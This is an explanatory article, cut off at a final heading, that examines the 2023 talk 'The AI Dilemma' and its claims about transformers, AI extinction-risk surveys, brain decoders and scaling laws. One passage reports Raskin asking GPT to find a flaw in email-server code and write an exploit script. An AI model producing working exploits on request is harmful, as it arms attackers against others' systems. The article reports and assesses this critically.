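# "Everything Is Language": Raskin's Claim About Transformers and Harari's Claim About Civilization

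## The 2023 talk, the essays that followed and their reception

"Everything is language" is shorthand for an idea about artificial intelligence that Aza Raskin and Tristan Harris presented to a wide public in their March 2023 talk, *The AI Dilemma*. Raskin told the audience that with the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, "you can start to treat absolutely everything as language", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. By "everything" he meant images, sound, computer code, DNA and brain scans as well as text. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related claim about society. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that language is "the operating system of human culture" and that AI, having mastered it, "can now hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization".

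Raskin and Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the social harms of digital products. Harris is best known for *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. Harari wrote *Sapiens*, a popular history of the human species. Since 2017 Raskin has also worked on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. He mentioned it early in the talk to show that he did not oppose the technology. The project is based on the same assumption as his claim, that methods that work on human text will work on signals no human wrote.

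A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the predictions become good. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on an enormous amount of text. The text is split into tokens, which are units such as a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the model is trained mainly to predict the next token from those before it. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. A token could also be a small patch of an image, because the procedure doesn't require text. Raskin's claim starts from this possibility.

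### From private briefings to a public argument

The talk began as a slide presentation for heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, which Harris and Raskin based on worries that people inside AI companies had brought to the Center for Humane Technology, according to the Center's podcast page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). A later page from the Center, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, dates the recorded version to 9 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later (Fortune, 2023), so Harris and Raskin were arguing from GPT-3, ChatGPT, image generators and a handful of recent papers.

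On 24 March the Center released the talk as a podcast episode, and the *New York Times* ran the joint essay with Harari, which does mention GPT-4. In late April Harari made the argument alone, in an essay for *The Economist* and in a talk at the Frontiers Forum, a science meeting in Switzerland.

The two claims appeared together from the start. After a run of demonstrations, Raskin said that an AI using transformers "treats everything as language", and he called the result "the total decoding and synthesizing of reality". In his next sentence he credited Harari, whom he called a friend, with the comparison that AI is to "the virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Raskin added that laws and religions are language, and that nation states and friendships depend on it. A non-human that can compose a persuasive story would then be "a zero-day vulnerability for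 the operating system of humanity". In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Raskin meant that human institutions have no defence ready against persuasive stories from a machine.

He added, again citing Harari, that non-humans had last created persuasive myths at "the advent of religion". This is hard to reconcile with the essay that followed two weeks later, in which Harari and colleagues wrote that the gods people worship came from the imagination of "some prophet, poet or politician". They also wrote that AI is new because humans have so far created all of human culture.

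The word "language" changes meaning partway through Raskin's passage. When he calls DNA a language, he means that it is a sequence whose missing parts a model can learn to predict. When he says that laws are language, he means that people make and keep laws by talking and writing to each other. A model could be very good at predicting every kind of sequence and still have no power over a court or a parliament, so the step from the first meaning to the second needs an argument, which Raskin did not give. The step is even harder to see in the essay, which drops transformers, DNA and brain scans and reduces the engineering claim to a remark that most key AI skills come down to generating and manipulating language, "whether with words, sounds or images".

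### The charge of panic-mongering

The first reviews were hostile and criticized the talk's tone. Steven Levy, a veteran technology journalist who had been in the audience, published "How to Start an AI Panic" in WIRED that same month. He agreed that companies should be thoughtful in releasing AI, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology coverage, quotes that line in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* and is harsher than Levy. She named Harris as one of two leading examples of "doomers", a derisive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. She was most critical of those "whose AI panic is their product". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* criticizes Harris and Raskin as "science populists". The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan had coined that label, with Harari in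 mind, for storytellers who spin sensational tales around scientific facts.

Some of this was unfair to the speakers. Weiss-Blatt described a lecture on how AI could wipe out humanity, but Raskin told the audience that they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", in which a self-improving machine outgrows human control, though he thought it a real concern. Most of the talk was about fraud, fake voices, surveillance, chatbots that befriend children, and companies racing each other to release products. Weiss-Blatt also quoted the nuclear comparison as ending in "everything else", but the transcript has "the virtual and symbolic world". Without that limit, the comparison is merely alarming and loses its connection with language.

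Still, the speakers had given listeners reason to come away thinking about human extinction. Harris opened with a statistic about it and returned to that statistic near the end.

In these attacks, the reviewers hardly mentioned the claim about transformers. Whether one network design can handle both pictures and DNA doesn't depend on the campaigners' motives or the tone of their slides. Perhaps the reviewers thought the claim was right, or perhaps it was harder for a journalist to check than a survey.

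### Half of AI researchers, a ten percent chance

Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from their inability to control AI. He asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing. The Center for Humane Technology listed the statistic as the first takeaway on its podcast page, and the *New York Times* essay opens with the plane analogy.

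The number comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run the same poll several times. The group sent the 2022 survey to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about one in six, replied. Two of the questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports a median answer of 5% to the question about future AI advances in general and 10% to the question about humans failing to control advanced AI.

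Grace's team did not ask every respondent every question. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who checked the claim in the spring of 2023, found that only 162 of the 738 respondents had answered the question about control. She counted 81 who said 10% or more, and these were the "half of AI researchers" in the claim. The writer Mathias Sundin made a similar complaint against Harris and Harari by name in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, and referred his readers to Mitchell.

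The small count matters less than it seems to. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics that mainly discusses the 2023 round, Grace explains that respondents are randomly assigned different versions of a question. The others answered different wordings rather than skipping the topic. If the 162 people are a random draw from the respondents, a share of one half has a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way, which is tolerable for a figure used as a slogan.

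The wording is a bigger problem. Harris dropped "disempowerment", which turned every answer into a forecast of extinction. Harari and colleagues restored the word but mismatched the question and the figure. They wrote of extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems", which is close to the general question, but their 10% came from the question about control. The two medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the likelier of the two, yet it received the higher number. Separate groups answered the two questions, and people asked for a small probability tend to choose 5 or 10, so the gap is probably weak evidence of what researchers believe.

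A larger survey in 2023 gives a better estimate. Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, responded. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Harris's "half" is therefore at the top of the range, and "between two fifths and a half" would have been safer. Worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys. AI Impacts counters that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started reached the final page, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. The last point is the most persuasive, because those respondents had little reason to take part out of fear.

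The airplane analogy still fails, because an aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on tests and on records of past failures. Grace herself writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She makes the more modest claim that they refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Other critics reject the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents an objection to its framing alongside a wider complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked them to write in the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 11%, ahead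 of misuse and misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

The two questions measure different things, so the 3% does not refute the 10%. A person can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. The newer sample is also not clearly better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4,260 answers they analysed came from 99,516 invitations, a little over 4%.

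More recent evidence suggests greater concern, though none of it repeats the original measurement on researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a policy view that people could hold at many different levels of estimated risk. Individual estimates have also become more public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%.

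In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts, so their agreement with Harris's figure doesn't independently support it.

### The language argument since 2023

The Center for Humane Technology counts 3.6 million views of the talk and says that the material informed briefings to state governors. It also credits the talk with bringing ideas such as "the AI race" and "systemic vulnerabilities" into mainstream conversation, but does not mention transformers or language. The Center's four takeaways of March 2023, which appeared within about two weeks of the recording, did not mention them either. They covered the extinction figure and the technology race, the failure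 to manage social media, the lack of guardrails and the shortcomings of press coverage. Harris and Raskin had used "everything is language" to explain why progress was so fast, but their case for slower public release did not depend on it. They argued that companies under competitive pressure were selling systems that the companies did not understand.

Harris has continued his public campaign on the same basis. In 2026 he told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc*, Daniel Roher's documentary about the hopes and fears surrounding AI, would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI". In her Techdirt review, Weiss-Blatt took his endorsement as a warning. She accused the film of false balance, wrote that it "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it", and quoted another reviewer's complaint that Roher is too gentle with the people he interviews.

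## How transformers process images, sound, code and brain scans

Raskin explained the transformer in about a minute. He described how a model learns from text by prediction, then told the audience that "this works for almost anything", according to The Singju Post. He also said the model takes around 200 lines of code. Its core is short enough to go through step by step.

### From tokens to attention

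*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a program for translating between human languages. The program splits a sentence into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In the original model, each vector had 512 numbers, which training adjusted along with the rest of the network. The program then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence.

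Attention comes next. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The raised T means K is turned on its side, so that QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens. The score is high when one token's query lines up with the other's key. The symbol d is the length of a query or key, which was 64 in the original model. Longer vectors tend to produce larger scores, and very large scores slow learning, so the network divides the scores by √d. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values. In "the cup fell because it was wet", a trained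 model might put most of the weight for "it" on "cup", and the new vector for "it" would then contain information about the cup.

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations side by side, then passed each token through a small network, and repeated both steps in layers. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the program sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so that the model can't copy the answer.

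The formula takes no account of order. Without position vectors, and with every token able to draw on every other, "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three output vectors in a different order. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes attention as message passing on "a set of vectors", and a set has no order. This is why Vaswani and colleagues had to add positions. It is also why the design isn't tied to language. The formula accepts any collection of vectors, and the network has to get everything else about a sentence or a picture from the position vectors and from training.

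### A picture as 196 tokens

Three years later another Google team applied the design to pictures with as few changes as possible. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts each picture into square patches 16 pixels wide. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these numbers into a token vector, the program adds a position vector, and the rest of the network is an ordinary transformer.

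Attention over 196 patches needs 38,416 scores, one for each pair. (The actual model has slightly more, because it adds one token to collect the result.) If every pixel were a token, there would be 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs to score in every layer. The model uses patches to save computation, not because a 16-by-16-pixel square is a natural unit of pictures in the way that a word is a natural unit of English.

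The model started with no information about which patches were neighbours, because the team only numbered them in order. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the grid from examples, though it needed many of them. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides small filters across a picture, so the importance of neighbouring pixels is built into its design. Convolutional networks did better than the transformers when trained on 1.3 million images, but the largest transformer overtook them with about 300 million. It labelled 88.55% of the images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, after about a quarter of the training computation of a leading convolutional network.

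In Raskin's account in The Singju Post, a model learns from image patches by filling in a missing part of the picture or guessing the next one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mainly trained their model to classify labelled pictures. They also tried hiding patches and having a smaller model predict them. That model reached 79.9% on ImageNet, two points better than training from scratch and four points worse than first training on labelled pictures. An earlier transformer called image GPT did learn by generating pixels, on shrunken pictures with fewer colours, and reached 72%. So by 2020 the transformer worked very well on images, but the training method that had made it so successful with text did not yet work as well.

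### What "treated as language" can mean

The phrase covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the data can be cut into tokens. This is true of all Raskin's examples, but also of any digital file, and a model may still learn nothing useful from the tokens.

A stronger claim is that a model can learn the data by predicting missing or next tokens. Only experiments on each kind of data can settle this. Raskin described this kind of learning, and his examples support the claim for text, speech and computer code, but he gave no example for DNA.

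The strongest claim is that the data has a grammar and a meaning and that someone uses it to communicate. Text qualifies, and so does most code, which programmers write for each other as well as for machines. DNA has patterns that a model can learn and that cells act on, but no one uses DNA to communicate. An fMRI scan records changes in blood oxygen. Wi-Fi routers do send messages, but the system that Harris described ignores them and uses how bodies and furniture distort the signal. Apart from text, speech and code, the examples in the talk are not languages in this sense.

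### The demonstrations in the talk

Raskin asked his audience to see the demonstrations as "essentially one mega demo". The speakers rarely named their sources, but the descriptions fit published work. The pictures from brain scans match a method that *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* (Takagi and Nishimoto, 2023) summarised and extended a few months later. The "inner monologue" matches a decoder by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues, which UT Austin News described in *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023). The Wi-Fi example probably comes from *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023). The copied voice fits VALL-E, a Microsoft system described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023).

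| Demonstration | Did it use a transformer? | Did it predict tokens? | Did it do what the talk said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a text prompt (DALL-E 2) | In part | No, it used diffusion | Yes |
| Image from fMRI (Takagi and Nishimoto) | Inside the image generator, not in the step that reads the scan | No, it used linear regression and diffusion | In part: often the right kind of scene, with unreliable detail |
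| "Inner monologue" from fMRI (Tang and colleagues) | Yes | Words, but not brain data | No, it described silent films |
| People's positions from Wi-Fi (Geng and colleagues) | No, it used convolution and simpler networks | No | In part: there was no test through walls |
| Voice from a three-second sample (VALL-E) | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw in code (GPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Raskin's own account |

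VALL-E is the best support for Raskin's claim outside text and code. A separate compression program turns short slices of sound into codes from a fixed list. The model receives the text to be spoken and the codes of the voice sample, and predicts the codes that should follow. Raskin called these codes "micro phonemes", but phonemes are only the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. The codes also preserve the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room, which helps make the copy convincing. "You can't tell," Raskin said after playing a clip. The 2023 paper reported only that VALL-E beat earlier systems, but *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported that its successor reached human parity on two standard collections of speech.

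For code, Raskin described his own trial and did not cite a paper. He pasted part of an email server's program into GPT and asked for a weakness and a script to exploit it. Language models can process code because programs are text and the models train on large amounts of them.

The Wi-Fi system has the least to do with language. Geng and colleagues used three transmitting and three receiving antennas and fed the signal measurements into simple neural networks, which turned them into something like an image. A convolutional network then located the people in it. They trained the system to match the output of an existing camera-based program on synchronised video. In rooms from the training set, the system scored 43.5 out of 100 for locating people, against 84.7 for a camera-based version. In a new room layout, its score fell to 27.3 and the camera-based version's fell to 60.6. It also performed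 poorly when three or more people were present.

Raskin told the audience that such hardware can track people in the dark and "also through walls". The claim about the dark is fair, because radio waves don't depend on light. However, the data came from an office and a classroom, with the antennas and the people in the same space. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that captured a human figure through a wall, but it used specialised radar, not the ordinary routers Raskin had in mind.

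### Diffusion and token prediction

Image generation is the example most of the audience would have known, but by 2023 it had largely moved away from the method Raskin described. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, mentions earlier systems that trained transformers on "text tokens followed by image tokens". Such a model takes a caption and then produces the picture one token at a time, as if continuing the text. OpenAI's first DALL-E worked this way in 2021 and fits Raskin's account.

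DALL-E 2 generates images by diffusion. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and having a network estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the noise the network estimates in many small steps, guided by the prompt. Each step revises the whole picture rather than predicting the next token.

Using a transformer and predicting tokens are therefore separate design choices, and engineers have since combined them in different ways. OpenAI's video generator Sora (2024) cuts video into patches that extend over space and time, then uses a transformer to remove noise from all of them together. Stable Diffusion 3, from the same year, also uses a transformer, in place of the convolutional network in earlier versions. In 2025 OpenAI returned to token prediction for the images that GPT-4o makes in ChatGPT. The image and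 video generators of 2026 probably build on designs like these, though companies disclose little about their newest products.

DNA models vary in a similar way. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learns by predicting the next letter of a genome, as Raskin would expect, but most of its layers use a form of convolution and only a few use attention. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, does contain a transformer, but it learns to predict laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is, from a stretch of DNA. Raskin was right that transformers would spread to many kinds of data, but wrong to suggest that they all learn in the same way.

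### What brain decoders recover

The brain-scan demonstrations probably alarmed the audience most, and Raskin used them to argue that people need a legal right to their own thoughts. Takagi and Nishimoto worked with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. They used linear regression, a much older and simpler technique than a transformer, to convert the scans into two sets of numbers, one for the picture's rough layout and one for its caption. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, then made an image from those numbers. The researchers described the images as blurred but said they kept the general content of the photographs.

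Raskin said the AI "does not get to see the original image". This is true of the generator, but the procedure that chose the pictures for publication did use the original. In their first paper, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each scan and showed the one most similar to the original. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They shuffled the brain data to remove any information about the photographs, generated five images and picked the best. The results still looked convincing. By then, Takagi and Nishimoto had switched to showing images chosen at random.

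Shirakawa and colleagues trace the problem to the photographs and to the regression. The photographs fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the same groups appear in the training set and the test set. Regression of this kind can only blend what it has already met. If y₁ to y_N are the numbers that describe the N training pictures, the prediction for a new scan is always

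ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where the new scan determines the weights m. When the researchers removed a whole group from training, such as the skiing pictures, the method often failed to place a single test picture from that group correctly. They conclude that these systems mostly sort a scan into a familiar category, and that the image generator then invents a realistic picture to go with it. Even with perfect information about the original photograph in place of a brain scan, the generator produced a picture with the same subject but a different appearance.

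The same test weakens the usual evidence for the method. Takagi and Nishimoto report that a reconstruction matches its own photograph better than another one about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that removing the 7% of their test photographs that were in Stable Diffusion's training data made no difference. But Shirakawa and colleagues found that such scores often stay above chance even when the method gets the category completely wrong.

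Shirakawa's team has an interest in the outcome, because an older method from the same laboratory came out best in the comparison, partly on the laboratory's own dataset. The shuffling test, which gave the most damaging result, doesn't depend on that. The team doesn't say that reconstruction is impossible. In its simulations, more varied training pictures allowed correct predictions for new ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) adds that genuine and spurious reconstructions "look equally realistic", because the generator makes everything look realistic. A better test is to pick the right original from many candidates.

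The "inner monologue" decoder has a firmer basis, although Raskin misdescribed it. Tang and colleagues scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories. One fMRI image can cover the response to as many as 20 words, so the words can't be read directly from it. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, GPT-1, an early transformer, generates likely English wordings. A model of the listener's brain predicts the response to each, and the decoder keeps the wording whose predicted response best fits the scan. The scans are therefore used only to choose among the transformer's outputs.

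In the clip that Raskin showed, the participants were watching silent films. The decoder's output began "I see a girl that looks just like me", but the "I" is poor evidence of an inner voice because the decoder is bad at pronouns. Huth told reporters, "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom", according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. A better example for Raskin would have been the same study's test in which people silently told themselves a short story. The decoder was less accurate there, but the researchers could tell from its output which of five stories a person was imagining, as NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports. A decoder trained on one person did not work on another, and participants could defeat it by thinking about something else.

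Progress since then has been real but limited. PsyPost's *Mind captioning* describes a study in which Tomoyasu Horikawa used brain scans of six people to produce text descriptions of silent clips. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and French institutes, reports decoding words from cheaper or faster sensors on or near the scalp. Using data from 723 people and five million words, it found that accuracy rose steadily with more data, but it still calls decoding language without surgery "an open challenge". *Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 system for scalp electrodes, recovers keywords and has a language model write a sentence around them. Its developers argue that recovering a compressed meaning is a more realistic goal than recovering the full sentence.

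Raskin also predicted that "certainly the next couple of years we'll be able to start decoding dreams". In a weak sense, this had already happened in 2013, when Horikawa and colleagues used fMRI to identify the kinds of objects in people's dreams. *Making Your Dreams A Reality* (2025) points out that such work stopped at broad categories, and sets out to turn dream scans into video. If Raskin meant pictures of what a sleeper saw, the forecast has not come true.

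His reasoning was that the visual cortex "sort of runs in reverse" in a dream, so a decoder for seen pictures should also work on dreams. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews the nearest well-studied case, people imagining pictures while awake. It reports that imagining reuses some of the brain activity of seeing, but the signal is weaker and the overlap is poor for visual detail. Across five decoders, accuracy was between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. In every study that scored the images, participants were recalling a picture they had memorised, so the researchers could compare the result with the original. A dream has no original, so researchers can check a decoded dream only against what the sleeper remembers on waking.

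## Whether a shared design unified AI research and sped it up

Raskin attributed AI's rapid progress to the spread of transformers. When he was in college, he said, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation each had their own textbooks and buildings. In 2017 the fields "started to become one", according to The Singju Post. He said an advance in any part of AI then became an advance in every part, because researchers could "just copy paste", making progress "immediately multiplicative". Harris said that when the fields were separate, researchers "might get two percent, three percent improvements", but now "everyone's contributing to one curve".

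Neither speaker said what those percentages measured, and taken literally they are too small to explain much. If five fields each found one 3% improvement a year and all five could use every improvement, each field would improve by about 16% a year (1.03⁵) instead of 3%. But language modelling had been improving far faster than that on its own. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but pooling small gains from a handful of fields could not produce such a rate. A merger would have to work some other way, perhaps by drawing in more people, which Raskin also mentioned.

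### When the fields converged

The transformer reached different fields years apart. It began in translation in 2017 and did not become competitive in image recognition until 2020. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) still describes the convolutional network as the dominant design in computer vision, though it calls the transformer a "gamechanger" in the field. Image generators largely moved away from the transformer in 2022 and began to return to it around 2024. Raskin allowed for some of this delay, saying the new engine "slept for around three years" before it revved up in 2020.

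The fields had also started to converge well before 2017. In 2012 a convolutional network, AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and over the next few years speech and translation researchers replaced their older systems with neural networks. By 2016 vision and translation researchers used different network designs but the same basic training method, and often the same chips and software. Raskin was comparing 2017 with his student days in the early 2000s, so he credited the transformer with changes that earlier neural networks had brought about.

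Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, had made much the same argument in a Twitter thread in December 2021. He recalled that outsiders couldn't read some fields' papers, put the transformer at about 200 lines of code, and said that people could now "copy paste" ideas across AI. Raskin repeats all of these details in the talk, so he probably drew on the thread, directly or at second hand. Karpathy's chronology was more accurate. He wrote that the fields moved to neural networks during the 2010s, and that the networks themselves had begun to look identical only in the previous two years or so. He added that the main remaining differences were the data and how a problem is converted into and out of the transformer's format.

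AI research did converge on the transformer, but not necessarily because the transformer was better at everything. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. Their best network labelled 90.4% of ImageNet correctly after roughly 110,000 core hours of initial training on Google's chips. They estimated that a vision transformer that scored 90.2% would have needed about 120,000. The comparison slightly favours the convolutional network, because the team had optimised it for those chips. Even so, they found "no strong evidence" that vision transformers perform better in a fair comparison, and noted that many earlier papers had compared them with weak convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reported a modernised convolutional network that could compete with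 leading vision transformers.

Smith's team suggested that transformers have a practical advantage because engineers can use similar components for several modalities. This supports Raskin's account of convenience and shared tools, but it doesn't make transformers better at processing pictures.

Language models have meanwhile become less uniform. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, two families of open models available in 2026, use attention in only a minority of their layers. Most of the other layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts.

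### What carries over from one modality to another

"Copy paste" could mean that researchers reuse a method from another field, which happens often and doesn't require a common network design. Smith and colleagues found that their convolutional networks improved with computing power along the same kind of curve as language models. As with language models, the best way to use more computing power was to increase the size of the model and the amount of training together.

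It could also mean that training on one modality makes a model better at another, and here the evidence is more mixed. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and molecules. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers), trained on D₁ tokens of one modality and D₂ of another, they proposed:

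L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first part is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one modality. C is the most that the two modalities can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, since the modalities share the same parameters and training. The researchers estimated A, B, C, α and β separately for each pair of modalities.

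The modalities help each other only when C is larger than the two competition terms combined. Those terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, so a pair that interferes in a small model can become helpful in a large one. Aghajanyan's team tested the law by training a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding single-modality models. But if C is small for a pair, the benefit stays small at any scale. Raskin's "immediately multiplicative" therefore overstates the effect, because the benefit depends on the pair, may appear only in large, expensive models, and has a limit.

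A 2025 successor from Apple and Sorbonne University, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* by Mustafa Shukor and colleagues, compared 457 models of text and images. Some processed images through a separate network first, while others fed text and image patches into one transformer from the start. The single transformer did at least as well, and better at small sizes, which favours Raskin. But the models improved further when the researchers added groups of parameters that could specialise, some of which came to handle mainly text or mainly images.

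### The transformer's share of progress

Two studies give very different estimates of how much the transformer contributed to language models. Both use a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, its gain is 10.

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models and estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). All improvements in algorithms from 2014 to 2023, which in this study include better data, came to about 22,000-fold. Because gains multiply, shares are calculated with logarithms, and the transformer accounts for about 20% of the algorithmic improvement (log 7.2 divided by log 22,000). The computing power used for training also grew about a million-fold over the period, and including that growth lowers the transformer's share to about 8%. Ho's team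 warns that this may be too low if the transformer is what made using so much computing power worthwhile.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extended to 2023 computing budgets, the trend gives a 352-fold gain, or 72% of the algorithmic progress the team could account for. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data contributed another 16%.

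The 72% rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an earlier version of the calculation as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The 72% also depends on the team's total gain of only 3,360. Against Ho's 22,000, a gain of 352 would be about 59%. The transformer probably accounts for between a fifth and three fifths of algorithmic progress in language models.

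However, neither study measures the effect of merging fields. Both compare language models with other language models, and the transformer would have brought the same gain even if vision researchers had never adopted it. Ho's team tested whether progress sped up after particular dates. The start of 2017 stood out, which fits Raskin's chronology, but the other cut-off years made little difference and the team had few models from before 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

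Data may have mattered more than design in the years since. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public model recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better models improved it 3.7-fold. Their tests were small and fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for the largest systems. If it does, it counts against Raskin's claim, because improvements in data are the hardest to copy between fields. For example, a cleaner collection of web pages is of little use to someone decoding brain scans.

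AI progress sped up after the talk, but the timing suggests a cause other than a shared design. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024. Around that time, companies turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also credits reasoning models.

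Anthropic's figures show how much this later training can add. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Models are still trained first on the kind of prediction Raskin described, but that training no longer accounts for all of their ability.

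Kaplan also credits algorithmic progress with keeping most Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI, on a trends page updated in November 2026, instead describes AI progress as "dominated by scale" and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The two views are easier to reconcile if Gundlach's team is right that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at scale, and neither view requires AI's fields to have merged. Raskin's best example might be reinforcement learning, which researchers had developed largely for games and robots before language-model developers adopted it, though those developers could have applied it to other network designs too.

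### The forecast on competition mathematics

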